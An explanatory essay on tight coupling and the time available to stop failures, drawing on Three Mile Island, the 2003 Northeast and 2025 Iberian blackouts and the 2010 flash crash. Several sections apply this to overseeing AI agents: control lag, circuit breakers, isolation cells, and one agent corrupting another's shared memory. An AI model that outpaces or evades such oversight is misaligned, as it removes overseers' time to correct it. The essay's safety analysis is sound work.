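# When an AI failure can still be stopped: tight coupling, the speed of harm and the time to respond

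## Tight coupling and the time available to respond

A system is tightly coupled when it has little slack, so that trouble in one part passes quickly and directly to others. The American sociologist Charles Perrow made the term central to the study of accidents in *Normal Accidents*, a 1984 book about why nuclear plants, chemical works and similar systems sometimes fail in ways their operators did not foresee. Researchers in medicine, military affairs and computing have since used the idea. Some of them use it to ask whether a single failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system could lead to catastrophe.

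Most failures stay small because somebody notices and fixes them, as when a pump stops or an AI agent deletes the wrong file. (An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, often many in a row without a person approving each one.) One failure can cause permanent harm if the people and devices that could have stopped it don't act in time, so the outcome depends largely on how long they have. The response window is the time from the start of a failure to its point of no return, after which the available means can no longer prevent the outcome in question. This window lasts weeks in some systems and seconds in others.

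### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow started from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Faults occur in the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment, so designers add alarms, buffers and backups. In *Accidents, Normal* (2001), his encyclopedia entry on the theory, Perrow explained that two or more faults occasionally interact in a way nobody anticipated. Each fault may be trivial, but the safeguards do not cover the combination and the operators cannot make sense of what they see. If the system is also tightly coupled, the failures cascade. Perrow called this a normal accident, meaning that such accidents are inherent in the system, though he thought they were rare. Far more accidents come from the failure of a single component, and he considered those preventable.

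Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't easily see. Perrow's signs of it include feedback loops, controls that interfere with each other, and instruments that give only indirect readings. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage is interactively complex. An assembly line is "linear", because a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end.

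Coupling is the property that governs how far and how fast the surprise travels. Perrow gave these marks:

| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delays | Processing cannot wait | Processing can wait |
| Order of steps | Fixed | Changeable |
| Methods | Only one way to reach the goal | Alternatives exist |
| Slack in supplies, equipment and staff | Little | Some |
| Buffers and backups | Only those the designers built in | Others turn up by luck |
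| Substitutes | Few, and designed in | Others turn up by luck |

A system can be complex without being tightly coupled, or tightly coupled without being complex. A dam is linear but tightly coupled. When it breaks, everyone understands what is happening, but there may be nothing they can do about it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow put aircraft, space missions and military early warning in the same corner of his chart.

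Much of the table concerns time. A process that cannot pause goes on doing damage while the operators think. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a US health agency's summary of the book for people who work on patient safety, defines tight coupling entirely by time, as a process that has to finish within a certain period once it starts. The rows on buffers and substitutes concern what people have to respond with. People can improvise with whatever is available in a loosely coupled system, but in a tightly coupled one they have only what the designers provided for the failures they could foresee.

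Perrow argued that a tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast along a fixed path and only the top of the organisation sees the state of the whole. If the system is also complex, the people next to the equipment need discretion to act, because only they can make sense of small failures that combine in odd ways. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one system to have both central control and local discretion. Where the potential for catastrophe was great enough, he wanted society to abandon the system, scale it back, or redesign it to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

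Perrow was less gloomy about actual catastrophes than this suggests. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None caused a disaster on that scale, because the other conditions (the wind, a crowd nearby, no warning) were not all present. Warning time alone could matter a great deal. Perrow contrasted the Vaiont dam disaster in Italy, which came without warning and killed 3,000 people by his count, with the failure of the Teton dam in Idaho, which gave a few hours' notice and killed only a few. The dams differed in other ways too, so warning time may not account for all of the difference in deaths.

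Perrow also changed his view after the turn of the year 2000, when many computers mishandled the new date but the failures did not spread. He credited the enormous repair effort beforehand, but he also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had believed. The parts of a single plant or aircraft may be tightly coupled while its links to everything else are loose. Anyone who argues that one failure could bring down a civilisation has to explain how it would spread across those loose links.

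### Three Mile Island

Perrow built his theory on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident's timeline shows that having a long time to respond can help very little.

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear reaction. Both responses were automatic, and both worked. The relief valve should have closed about 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape from a core that was still hot. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed.

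About a hundred alarms went off within minutes, so the operators knew something was wrong, but they misunderstood what it was. No instrument measured the water level over the core, so they inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank. That level stayed high because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into the tank. Two minutes in, emergency pumps started automatically and poured in about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had been trained to fear an overfull system, and within a few minutes they shut one pump off and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute. They attributed the high temperature of the valve's drain pipe to leftover heat. They also took eight minutes to find a separate fault, a pair of closed valves on the backup feedwater lines, which did little damage itself but took up their attention.

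At 6:22 a.m. somebody closed the block valve, a backup valve on the same line, and stopped the leak after two hours and 22 minutes. Perrow credited the insight of someone who had just arrived, but one of the operators once said the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to try. By then the top of the core was above the water, and over half of the core melted. The crew did not correctly diagnose the leak until after the core was severely damaged, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The TMI-2 Accident*. The emergency pumps did not come back on until almost an hour after the valve was closed.

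Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island, three of which had happened before, and judged that the operators would have handled any one of them easily. A week after the accident, the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) listed six; the number depends on what one counts as a separate failure. Detection took seconds, and the remedy, closing one valve, was available throughout, but diagnosis took up the time the operators had to respond. Even without a diagnosis, the accident would have stayed minor if they had left the emergency pumps running, whatever they believed about the relief valve.

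### The race between harm and response

The accident suggests a simple test. A failure stays contained if

detection time + diagnosis time + decision time + action time < response window

The left-hand side is the response time. Its third term is decision latency, the time between a usable warning and a decision to act. It hardly mattered at Three Mile Island, where the people who needed to act were in the room, but in other accidents it takes up most of the time available to respond.

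Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, proposed something close to this for AI. They rate a system on four factors that decide whether a human can step in:

- the delay between the AI's output and its effect (seconds, minutes, hours)
- how well an operator can observe the system's state, from 0 to 5
- how often somebody looks
- how easily an operator can correct a fault, again from 0 to 5

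They also warn that the factors are linked, because operators of highly automated systems pay less attention and lose the skill to take over. Their list omits the decision itself, which matters when the person who understands the problem lacks the authority to act on it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) include the decision. They argue that a person who reviews an AI's actions must have good enough information, enough time to weigh it, the power to intervene and some way to change what happens next, and that approval is largely a formality without these.

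Automatic safeguards change the sum by settling its first three terms in advance. A circuit breaker is a rule or device that halts a process when a measured quantity crosses a limit, and the control rods at Three Mile Island worked this way. But a circuit breaker responds only to the quantity it measures, so its designers need to have picked the right one.

The right-hand side of the inequality depends on how the harm grows. At Three Mile Island water drained away at a fairly steady rate, some 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes. With a steady leak, ten times as much water lasts ten times as long. Harm that copies itself behaves very differently. Let H₀ be the harm at the start, counted in infected machines, say, and let d be the doubling time, in which the harm becomes twice as large. After a time t the harm is

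H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Suppose the response comes later than it might have, by a delay D. The harm is then

H(t + D) = H₀ × 2^((t + D)/d) = H(t) × 2^(D/d)

A delay of length D multiplies the harm by 2^(D/d), where d is the doubling time, regardless of how large the harm was when the delay began. A week's delay multiplies the harm by about five if the doubling time is three days, and a minute's delay multiplies it by about 133 if the doubling time is 8.5 seconds.

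Now let K be the largest harm that the response can handle: the number of machines a team can clean, or of patients the hospitals can treat. The window W closes when the harm reaches K. Setting H₀ × 2^(W/d) = K, dividing by H₀ and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

W = d × log₂(K/H₀)

If harm starts at one case (H₀ = 1) and the capacity is 1,000, responders have just under ten doublings before harm reaches capacity, since log₂(1,000) is about 9.97. That gives them about 30 days if the doubling time is three days, and about 85 seconds if it is 8.5 seconds. With the same capacity, they have time to hold more than one meeting in the first case but may not finish reading the alert in the second.

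| Doubling time | Capacity 1,000 | Capacity 10,000 | Capacity 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 30 days | 40 days | 60 days |
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 13 hours | 20 hours |
| 8.5 seconds | 85 seconds | 113 seconds | 169 seconds |

The time available to respond grows in proportion to the doubling time, but only with the logarithm of capacity. Ten times the capacity therefore adds only log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings, which is ten more days in the slow case and 28 more seconds in the fast one. Slowing the growth helps much more, since a doubling time twice as long gives a window twice as long. To have an hour to respond to harm that doubles every 8.5 seconds, responders would need the capacity for about 2^423 cases, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Unless that kind of failure runs out of things to spread to first, something has to stop it automatically or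 slow it down, because a bigger team won't be enough.

It usually does run out eventually, and to that extent the formula is too pessimistic. But the formula also treats K as fixed, when capacity can fall as the harm rises. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a communications failure hinders the emergency coordination needed to repair it, and the delay makes the failure worse. The window is then shorter than the formula gives.

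### Stopping the harm and undoing it

Containment means stopping a failure from spreading further, whether or not anyone can repair the damage already done. Repair can take far longer. At Three Mile Island, the crew stopped the leak in a little over two hours. Workers began removing fuel from the wrecked reactor, which never ran again, in October 1985 and finished in January 1990. They finished processing 2.23 million gallons of contaminated water in August 1993.

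Harm is irreversible in the strict sense if nobody could restore the earlier state at any cost people could pay. The deaths at Bhopal were irreversible in this sense, but the loss of the reactor was not, because people could have built another with enough money. When irreversible harm is possible, delaying a decision in order to learn more has a value of its own, which economists call quasi-option value.

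One accident can have several points of no return, each for a different outcome. The Three Mile Island crew acted too late to save the core, but in time to keep the containment building, the gas-tight shell around the reactor, from failing. As a result, the two million people nearby received an average radiation dose of about one millirem by the NRC's estimate, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Describing a failure as "unstoppable" is therefore incomplete without specifying which outcome could not be prevented.

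Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same distinctions to AI. They write that switching off a misbehaving model is often practical and effective, but it may not stop a wider process that other people and systems have already acted on, and it may not reverse the results. They also warn that a society's failure to recover by some date does not prove that it never will, and that anyone claiming a loss is permanent needs to explain why no realistic way to recover remains.

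### What Perrow's critics found

The oldest objection is that some organisations run dangerous systems for decades with very few accidents. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes how Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators, partly in reaction to Perrow, studied the organisations that run nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid, which they called high-reliability organisations. People in these organisations dwell on possible failures, distrust simple explanations, watch operations closely, prepare to recover from surprises and defer to whoever has the experience. The researchers also thought that such organisations escape Perrow's dilemma. As Williams and Yampolskiy summarise it, people on the spot make the decisions but everyone shares the same goals and culture, so they can act quickly and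 consistently.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reply in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that several of the systems in these studies were not tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers reduced the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them, and they keep aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it causes harm. The researchers visited aircraft carriers in peacetime, when the carriers could delay or divert a landing. These organisations had good habits, but they also had time to correct mistakes. The reply does not cover the nuclear plants on Dietterich's list, so the high-reliability case still has some force, though it is weakest for systems that nobody can pause.

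Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two schools. In this account, local practice drifts away from written procedure over years of safe running, which does no harm in ordinary times. When an emergency suddenly demands close coordination, the people involved are no longer good at it.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that Perrow's chart of systems by complexity and coupling predicts accident rates badly. He placed commercial aviation and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, where he expected the most danger, yet commercial aviation is remarkably safe and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Mining, which he placed among the loosely coupled systems, has killed a great many people. One reason for the poor predictions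 is that Perrow classified whole industries, although two plants in the same industry can have very different designs. He also conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred the coupling of some systems from how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

Leveson and colleagues also object that Perrow treated backups as almost the only safety measure. He was right that backups add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. But engineers can also remove a hazard, substitute a safer material, fit interlocks or loosen the coupling, several of which make a system simpler. They also don't need to foresee every accident. Dulac and colleagues point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink.

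Most of this criticism is right, and it refutes the claim that accidents are inevitable across whole industries. But it strengthens the argument about time, because if designers choose how tightly a system is coupled, they also choose how long people have to respond. Perrow would have agreed with much of this, since he recommended redesign himself. Both sides recognise cost as the obstacle, because tightly coupled designs are usually more efficient and somebody has to pay for slack.

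A newer objection is that people already understood the causes of many disasters. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, gives the example of a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, which failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile in the last days of the 1991 Gulf War. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers. The timing of the battery's software had degraded because it had been running continuously for so long. Specialists knew about the fault and had already written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for that long without a restart. A better culture in the field would not have helped. The study traces the failure to weak links between the contractors who wrote the software and the soldiers who used it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people knew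 of the hazards before Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger but did not act.

This is a good account of how failures begin. It also shows that there are often two periods in which people can respond. With the Scud in the air, the crew at Dhahran had almost no time. The people holding the patch had far more, and they spent it on other work. Their choice looks easier in hindsight than it was, because a known flaw can be hard to pick out in time when there are many others. Dulac and colleagues report that the space shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers, each permission to fly despite an unresolved problem, on a list of just over 4,000 critical components.

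### Perrow in AI research

In 2018, Matthijs Maas applied the theory of normal accidents to AI regulation. That same year, Dietterich argued that in high-stakes settings, an AI system and the people around it must together work as a high-reliability organisation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) applied the idea to human survival and suggested that researchers might one day turn the lessons of such organisations into quantitative principles for delegating work to powerful AI.

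In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) judged AI complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. That kept AI out of the dangerous corner of Perrow's chart. They expected this to change, and it did. *The CASE Framework* (2026) covers companies that run fleets of agents sharing memory, tools and message channels. Testing each agent separately does not test the fleet, because the total risk is the sum of the individual risks plus terms for every pair of agents that affect each other and for larger combinations. For example, one agent can contaminate another by writing something false into a shared store.

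The proposed remedies restore slack. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen before a consequential action, which lengthens the window because the system must wait for a person. *The CASE Framework* proposes circuit breakers on the exchanges between agents, and isolation cells, which are groups of agents with so few links to other groups that a cascade cannot spread beyond them. In the formula above, a cell caps the harm, and if the cap is below K, the window never closes. Cells are weaker against a shared cause, because agents in separate cells that run on the same underlying model may all fail at once without anything passing between them. This is a reason to use a variety of models on critical tasks, as the framework also requires.

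Regulation also addresses the speed and permanence of harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, risks are assessed by whether they have high velocity, compound or cascade, and are difficult or impossible to reverse.

Other work from 2026 concerns the organisations that build AI. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) interpret the Three Mile Island accident as the end of a long drift, in which staff handled small anomalies with workarounds until the workarounds became standard practice. They offer this as a complement to Perrow, and they see the same drift at AI companies, where each release that passes without disaster makes the next one easier to approve. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a problem that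 develops more slowly than a single failure. In what they call control lag, consequential changes to an AI system arrive at shorter intervals than its overseers need to assess them and adapt the safeguards. Control lag does not always lead to harm, since existing restrictions may already cover a change and a developer can postpone deployment until the assessment and safeguards are ready. If nobody postpones it, the people on duty when something fails will have to diagnose a system that its developers have not finished assessing.

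## The 2003 Northeast blackout and the failed alarm

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in northern Ohio spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario. It cut power to an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand, and more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants shut down. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the events, often to the second. For about an hour the failure could have been stopped, but the people in a position to act did not know it was happening. It then spread across the region in seven minutes, too fast for anyone to intervene.

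### The hour before the cascade

FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid in northern Ohio, relied on control-room alarms to learn of trouble. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), a regional coordinator, was supposed to catch what FirstEnergy missed. Both lost their main monitoring tools that afternoon, for unrelated reasons.

MISO's tool estimated the state of the grid every five minutes, so that a second program could test what would happen if any one line or plant failed. Bad data disrupted it at about 12:15. An analyst switched off the automatic timer while fixing the problem, got a good result at 13:00, and went to lunch without switching the timer back on. At about 14:40 staff noticed that the timer was off, but the tool then failed again because its model still included a line in southern Ohio that had gone out of service at 14:02. It was fully working again at 16:04,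 two minutes before the cascade began.

The timeline below gives the main events. A line "trips" when an automatic switch disconnects it. The percentages show each line's load at the time as a share of its emergency limit.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's monitoring tool stops giving usable results |
| 13:31 | A large generating unit near Cleveland shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy receives its last valid alarm; the alarm software fails soon afterwards |
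| 15:05:41 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and trips, at 44% |
| 15:32:03 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and trips, at 88% |
| 15:39 | Smaller lines around Akron begin to fail |
| 15:41:35 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree and trips for good, at 93% |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line trips on overload, and the cascade begins |
| 16:10:45 | The Northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid |
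| 16:13 | The cascade is over |

Grid operators have to keep the system able to survive the loss of any one line or plant. After such a loss, they have 30 minutes to prepare it for the next. Just before 15:05, the system could have survived any one of more than 800 such losses. The second line failed 26 minutes after the first, so a crew that noticed the first loss at once but took the full 30 minutes would not have been ready for the second. It would still have had another 30 minutes before Sammis–Star tripped. FirstEnergy's operators did not notice either loss when it happened.

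### How one lost line overloads the next

A cascade of overloads repeats a few steps:

1. A line trips. Customers go on drawing the same power, which shifts at once to the remaining lines.
2. Those lines carry more current and heat up. Voltage also falls, and at a lower voltage it takes more current to deliver the same power.
3. The hot metal expands and the line sags.
4. The line touches a tree or another wire, current runs to the ground, and a relay (a device that measures conditions on the line) disconnects it.
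5. The same demand now falls on even fewer lines.

When Hanna–Juniper tripped, the load on Star–South Canton jumped from an estimated 82% of its normal rating to 120%, and that line failed ten minutes later. The first three lines to fail were all within their emergency limits, but FirstEnergy had let trees grow too tall underneath them. Heating and sagging became the main cause of failures only as the load moved onto the smaller lines.

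This phase was slow because power lines take time to heat up. One of the smaller lines carried 160 to 180% of its normal rating for about 20 minutes before it sagged into a tree. Each failure put more strain on the remaining lines, but the grid settled after each one, and an operator who knew what was happening would have had minutes to respond.

Unlike the earlier lines, Sammis–Star tripped without touching anything. Its relay divided the line's voltage by its current and tripped the line if the result was too low, because a short circuit produces low voltage and high current. A severe overload on a weakened grid does the same, and the relay could not distinguish the two. The relay tripped on a backup setting called zone 3, which waits only a second or two before disconnecting the line. Over the next five minutes, another 13 important lines tripped on zone 3 or similar settings.

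The relays disconnected each line after a delay of a second or two. The Task Force thought that without these settings each line might have held for as long as 20 or 30 minutes, perhaps giving people enough time to recognise the problem and act. It did not blame the relays for the blackout, and it admitted that nobody could calculate exactly how long the lines would have lasted. But while each relay worked as intended for its own line, together they took away the time in which people could have saved the grid.

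The last stage took seconds. At 16:10:38 Cleveland lost its last major link to Pennsylvania, and power for Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit had to flow around Lake Erie through New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from around 300 MW to 3,700 MW, then reversed within about two seconds. Lines and generators disconnected automatically to prevent damage, and the region broke into electrical islands, most of which generated too little power to meet demand. Automatic equipment cut off roughly 25,000 MW of demand to restore the balance, but this failed in most places, partly because many generators had disconnected too early.

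The disturbance weakened with distance, and the denser high-voltage networks to the south and west absorbed it. Québec was almost unaffected because it exchanges power with its neighbours over direct-current links, which do not pass on swings in frequency. This looser coupling also means that Québec's neighbours cannot instantly support its grid when it loses a power station.

### Why silence looked like safety

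The fault in FirstEnergy's alarm software was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes happen to act in a particular order. An engineer at GE Energy, the supplier, told The Register (2004) that a coding error let two processes write to the same data structure at the same moment, which corrupted it. The two writes could collide only within a window of milliseconds. GE's engineers took about eight weeks to find the fault, and found it only by adding delays to the code to make the collision more likely.

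The alarm program stalled while handling one event, and new data piled up behind it. At 14:41 the server running it failed, and its work, including the stalled program, moved to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff received automatic pages about both failures and restarted the main server at 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every process running, so they thought they had fixed the problem. But the alarms were still frozen, and the staff never checked with the operators, who had not yet realised this.

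GE Energy (2004) objected to accounts that blamed its software for the blackout, pointing out that operators still had access to accurate information. This is true, and the Task Force found that the rest of the system kept collecting valid data. The Task Force also listed overgrown trees, FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own grid and weak support from the coordinators among the causes. But the operators had no reason to search the data for trouble, and doing so would have meant checking many separate screens by hand, some of which had slowed to one update a minute.

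An alarm system reports changes, so when nothing is changing, a working one and a broken one look the same to the person watching. FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio received no alarms and assumed that nothing had happened, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had a hundred alarms and misunderstood them. FirstEnergy could have set up its alarms to alert operators if they stopped working, but had not, even though the alarms had failed before.

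FirstEnergy's operators could still receive warnings by telephone. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), called to say that Star–South Canton had briefly tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no record of it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own equipment, and the operator replied that without an alarm there was no sign of a problem. From about 15:35 a nuclear plant on Lake Erie reported voltage spikes, and by 15:46 it was warning that it might shut down. Around this time FirstEnergy's operators began to believe that something was wrong, but on "somebody else's" system. Even at 15:56 they thought AEP must have lost major equipment.

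The operators had some reason to discount the calls. Each caller described one symptom, which a fault elsewhere could also have produced, and the operators weighed it against screens they trusted. Some of the reports were wrong or confusing. A tree-trimming crew saw a line strike a tree but named the wrong line, and FirstEnergy's display showed power flowing normally on the line they named. AEP's own staff had briefly treated their reading of the first trip as a fluke.

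Half a dozen independent reports are much harder to explain away than one, but only for someone who has heard them all. FirstEnergy's operators worked on opposite sides of a hallway, kept separate handwritten logs and had no wall map of the grid. The Task Force considered their failure to share information the most critical reason for the delay. More broadly, it found that the blackout would have stayed within FirstEnergy's area or never begun if people had followed the existing rules. That also counts against treating the blackout as a normal accident in Perrow's sense.

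At 15:42 an operator told the computer staff that nothing was updating. They discussed restarting the whole system, the only way to bring the alarms back, but decided against it because a restart would have left them with even less information while the grid was in danger. By 15:45 the shift supervisor was telling a manager that they seemed to be losing the system. Detecting and diagnosing the problem had taken 40 of the 60 minutes between the first line trip and the start of the cascade.

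### The small blackout that nobody ordered

The remedy was to cut off some customers on purpose, which engineers call shedding load. The Task Force concluded that shedding 1,500 MW in the Cleveland–Akron area before the Sammis–Star line tripped at 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout. That was about 22% of the area's demand that afternoon, and 2.4% of the load eventually lost across the whole region. Shedding 500 to 1,000 MW before 15:41 would also have kept Sammis–Star in service, according to the investigators' modelling.

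The exact deadline is uncertain. The same investigators wrote that by 15:46 even a large cut might have come too late to make a difference. If so, the operators understood their situation about a minute before they could no longer change it.

The operators could not have acted quickly in any case. FirstEnergy had few switches for cutting off customers remotely, and its plans mostly relied on sending staff out to do it by hand. AEP had recognised the overload on the Star–South Canton line and asked at 15:35 for a 350 MW cut in power trades, a measure that usually takes 30 to 60 minutes to work. The line failed six minutes after the request. The cut would have done little even if it had come in time, because most of the power on the line was not part of any trade it could reduce.

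Some utilities have a circuit breaker of the kind described earlier, which automatically cuts power to blocks of customers when the local voltage stays below a limit for several seconds. Cleveland and Akron had no such equipment, and the Task Force thought it might have prevented the cascade.

When people decide whether to shed load, they have reasons to hesitate. An operator who sheds load causes a blackout that is certain, visible and traceable to one person. If shedding load works, the larger blackout never happens, and nobody can prove that it would have. The Task Force therefore recommended that legislators and regulators protect operators who shed load under approved guidelines from lawsuits, and state publicly that shedding load is not a sign of failure.

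A rough calculation shows how much depends on what the operator thinks is at stake. Let p be the chance of a large blackout if nobody sheds load. Assume that shedding works and that every lost megawatt costs the same. Shedding S megawatts to protect L megawatts is then worthwhile if

p > S/L

With S = 1,500 and L = 61,800, the operator should act if the chance of a cascade is above 2.4%. An operator who thinks only the Cleveland–Akron area is at risk would use L = 6,715 and wait until the chance passed 22%. Planned cuts are usually shorter than uncontrolled ones, which lowers both thresholds. But people on duty can seldom estimate p, and nobody in Ohio had reason to think that eight states depended on their decision. An operator who acts on a 2.4% chance will also be wrong most of the time, and false alarms do harm too.

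Operators don't always hesitate to cut off customers. About half an hour after the cascade, operators in New England, whose grid had mostly survived, saw that falling voltage threatened it again and disconnected about 500 MW of customers by hand, which helped to stabilise the system. They knew they were in an emergency, and since a blackout in 1965 their region had required operators to be able to cut off customers within ten minutes. FirstEnergy's crew had no comparable training and never declared an emergency, so their inaction is weak evidence about how operators behave when they understand the choice.

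### Spain and Portugal, 2025

On 28 April 2025 continental Spain and Portugal lost all their power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) described it as the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years and the first ever caused by overvoltage.

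An alternating-current grid carries both the power that does useful work and reactive power, which does no work but supports the voltage. The Ohio grid was short of reactive power and its voltage fell, while Spain's grid had too much and its voltage rose. Many of the generators absorbing the excess in Spain had protective equipment that disconnected them if the voltage got too high. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

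Here too there was an earlier, slower phase, with significant voltage variations beginning at 10:30. Around midday the operators damped oscillations, which are swings of power across the European grid. But the measures they used also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raises the voltage. While the voltage was low during the swings, they had disconnected some of their shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. Spain's operators switch the reactors by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and they could not connect the rest in time.

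The first major loss of generation came at 12:32:57. Two more followed at 12:33:16 and 12:33:17, and by 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first, every alternating-current line to France and Morocco had disconnected. The 2003 cascade took seven minutes. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts this cascade at about 90 seconds, probably because it starts the count earlier. Either way, nobody had time to work out what was happening and switch in a reactor.

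Automatic load shedding operated in both countries but failed, which the panel attributed to the overvoltage. Disconnecting customers lightens the load on the lines, and lightly loaded lines push voltage up. Load shedding could have prevented the blackout in Ohio, but it may have made the overvoltage in Spain worse. The panel recommended redesigning these defences to handle fast changes in voltage.

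Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported for Euronews that the blackout also set off an argument about Spain's dependence on renewable energy, although the government and some experts rejected the idea that renewables had made the grid vulnerable. ENTSO-E found that many wind and solar plants ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage, and that some conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Spain also allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators disconnected.

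### Restarting the grid

Both grids came back because most of their equipment had survived. The relays that spread the blackout in 2003 also disconnected generators and lines before the surges could wreck them. Designers face a trade-off when they set a relay, because one that trips too readily helps to bring down the grid, while one that trips too late could leave turbines and transformers to be replaced after a blackout.

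Restarting a grid from nothing is called a black start. Most power plants need outside electricity for their pumps, fans and controls, so operators begin with the few that can start alone, often hydroelectric ones. They use these to energise a line to the next plant, and reconnect customers gradually so that demand never exceeds supply. Restoration was easier in part of the region in 2003 because an island of the grid, carrying about 5,700 MW and mostly in western New York, had stayed powered around the hydroelectric plants at Niagara and on the St. Lawrence River. Operators used it as the base for restoring both New York and Ontario. Spain and Portugal had no surviving island of that size, but the neighbouring European grid was still running.

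Portugal took 12 hours to restore its supply and Spain took 16, according to Digital Substation. In 2003, some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The 2003 cascade unfolded more slowly but took longer to repair, so the speed of a failure is a poor guide to how long its effects will last. Preparation matters more, and ENTSO-E asked grid operators to improve and test their black-start plants and the communications needed for a restart.

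Both events were costly despite the recovery. The 2003 blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. In Canada, economic output fell by 0.7% that August, the blackout reduced Ontario manufacturers' shipments by C$2.3 billion, and workers lost a net 18.9 million hours of work.

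## The 2010 flash crash, Knight Capital and automatic trading halts

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% in four and a half minutes and recovered most of the loss in the next fifteen. No news explained either movement. At the lowest point the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down almost 1,000 points. Financial markets can be as tightly coupled as a power grid, because programs trading in one market respond immediately to prices in another. But unlike grid operators, exchanges can stop trading for a few seconds with little harm, and they can cancel some of the trades afterwards.

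### The flash crash

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the crash together. Their report that autumn began with a large sale of E-minis, futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm set a program to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. The report did not name the firm, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

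The program aimed to sell 9% of whatever volume the market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, so it would finish once the market had traded about 833,000 contracts. High volume usually means plenty of buyers, but much of that afternoon's volume came from high-frequency traders (firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second) passing the same contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds before the price hit bottom, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Because the selling program's rate depended on total volume, this trading made it sell faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas a sale of that size within the previous year had taken the same firm more than five hours.

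Meanwhile, buyers were withdrawing. CME Group, which operates the futures exchange, told the Senate Banking Committee that around 2:45:28 the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts, and that the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell, usually 0.25 points, widened to 6.5. This triggered a circuit breaker that paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices started to rise almost as soon as trading resumed, and the E-mini was back at its earlier level by 2:55.

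The five-second pause stopped the programs from trading with each other while new buy orders came in. It didn't require anyone to diagnose the crash, which nobody could have done in that time.

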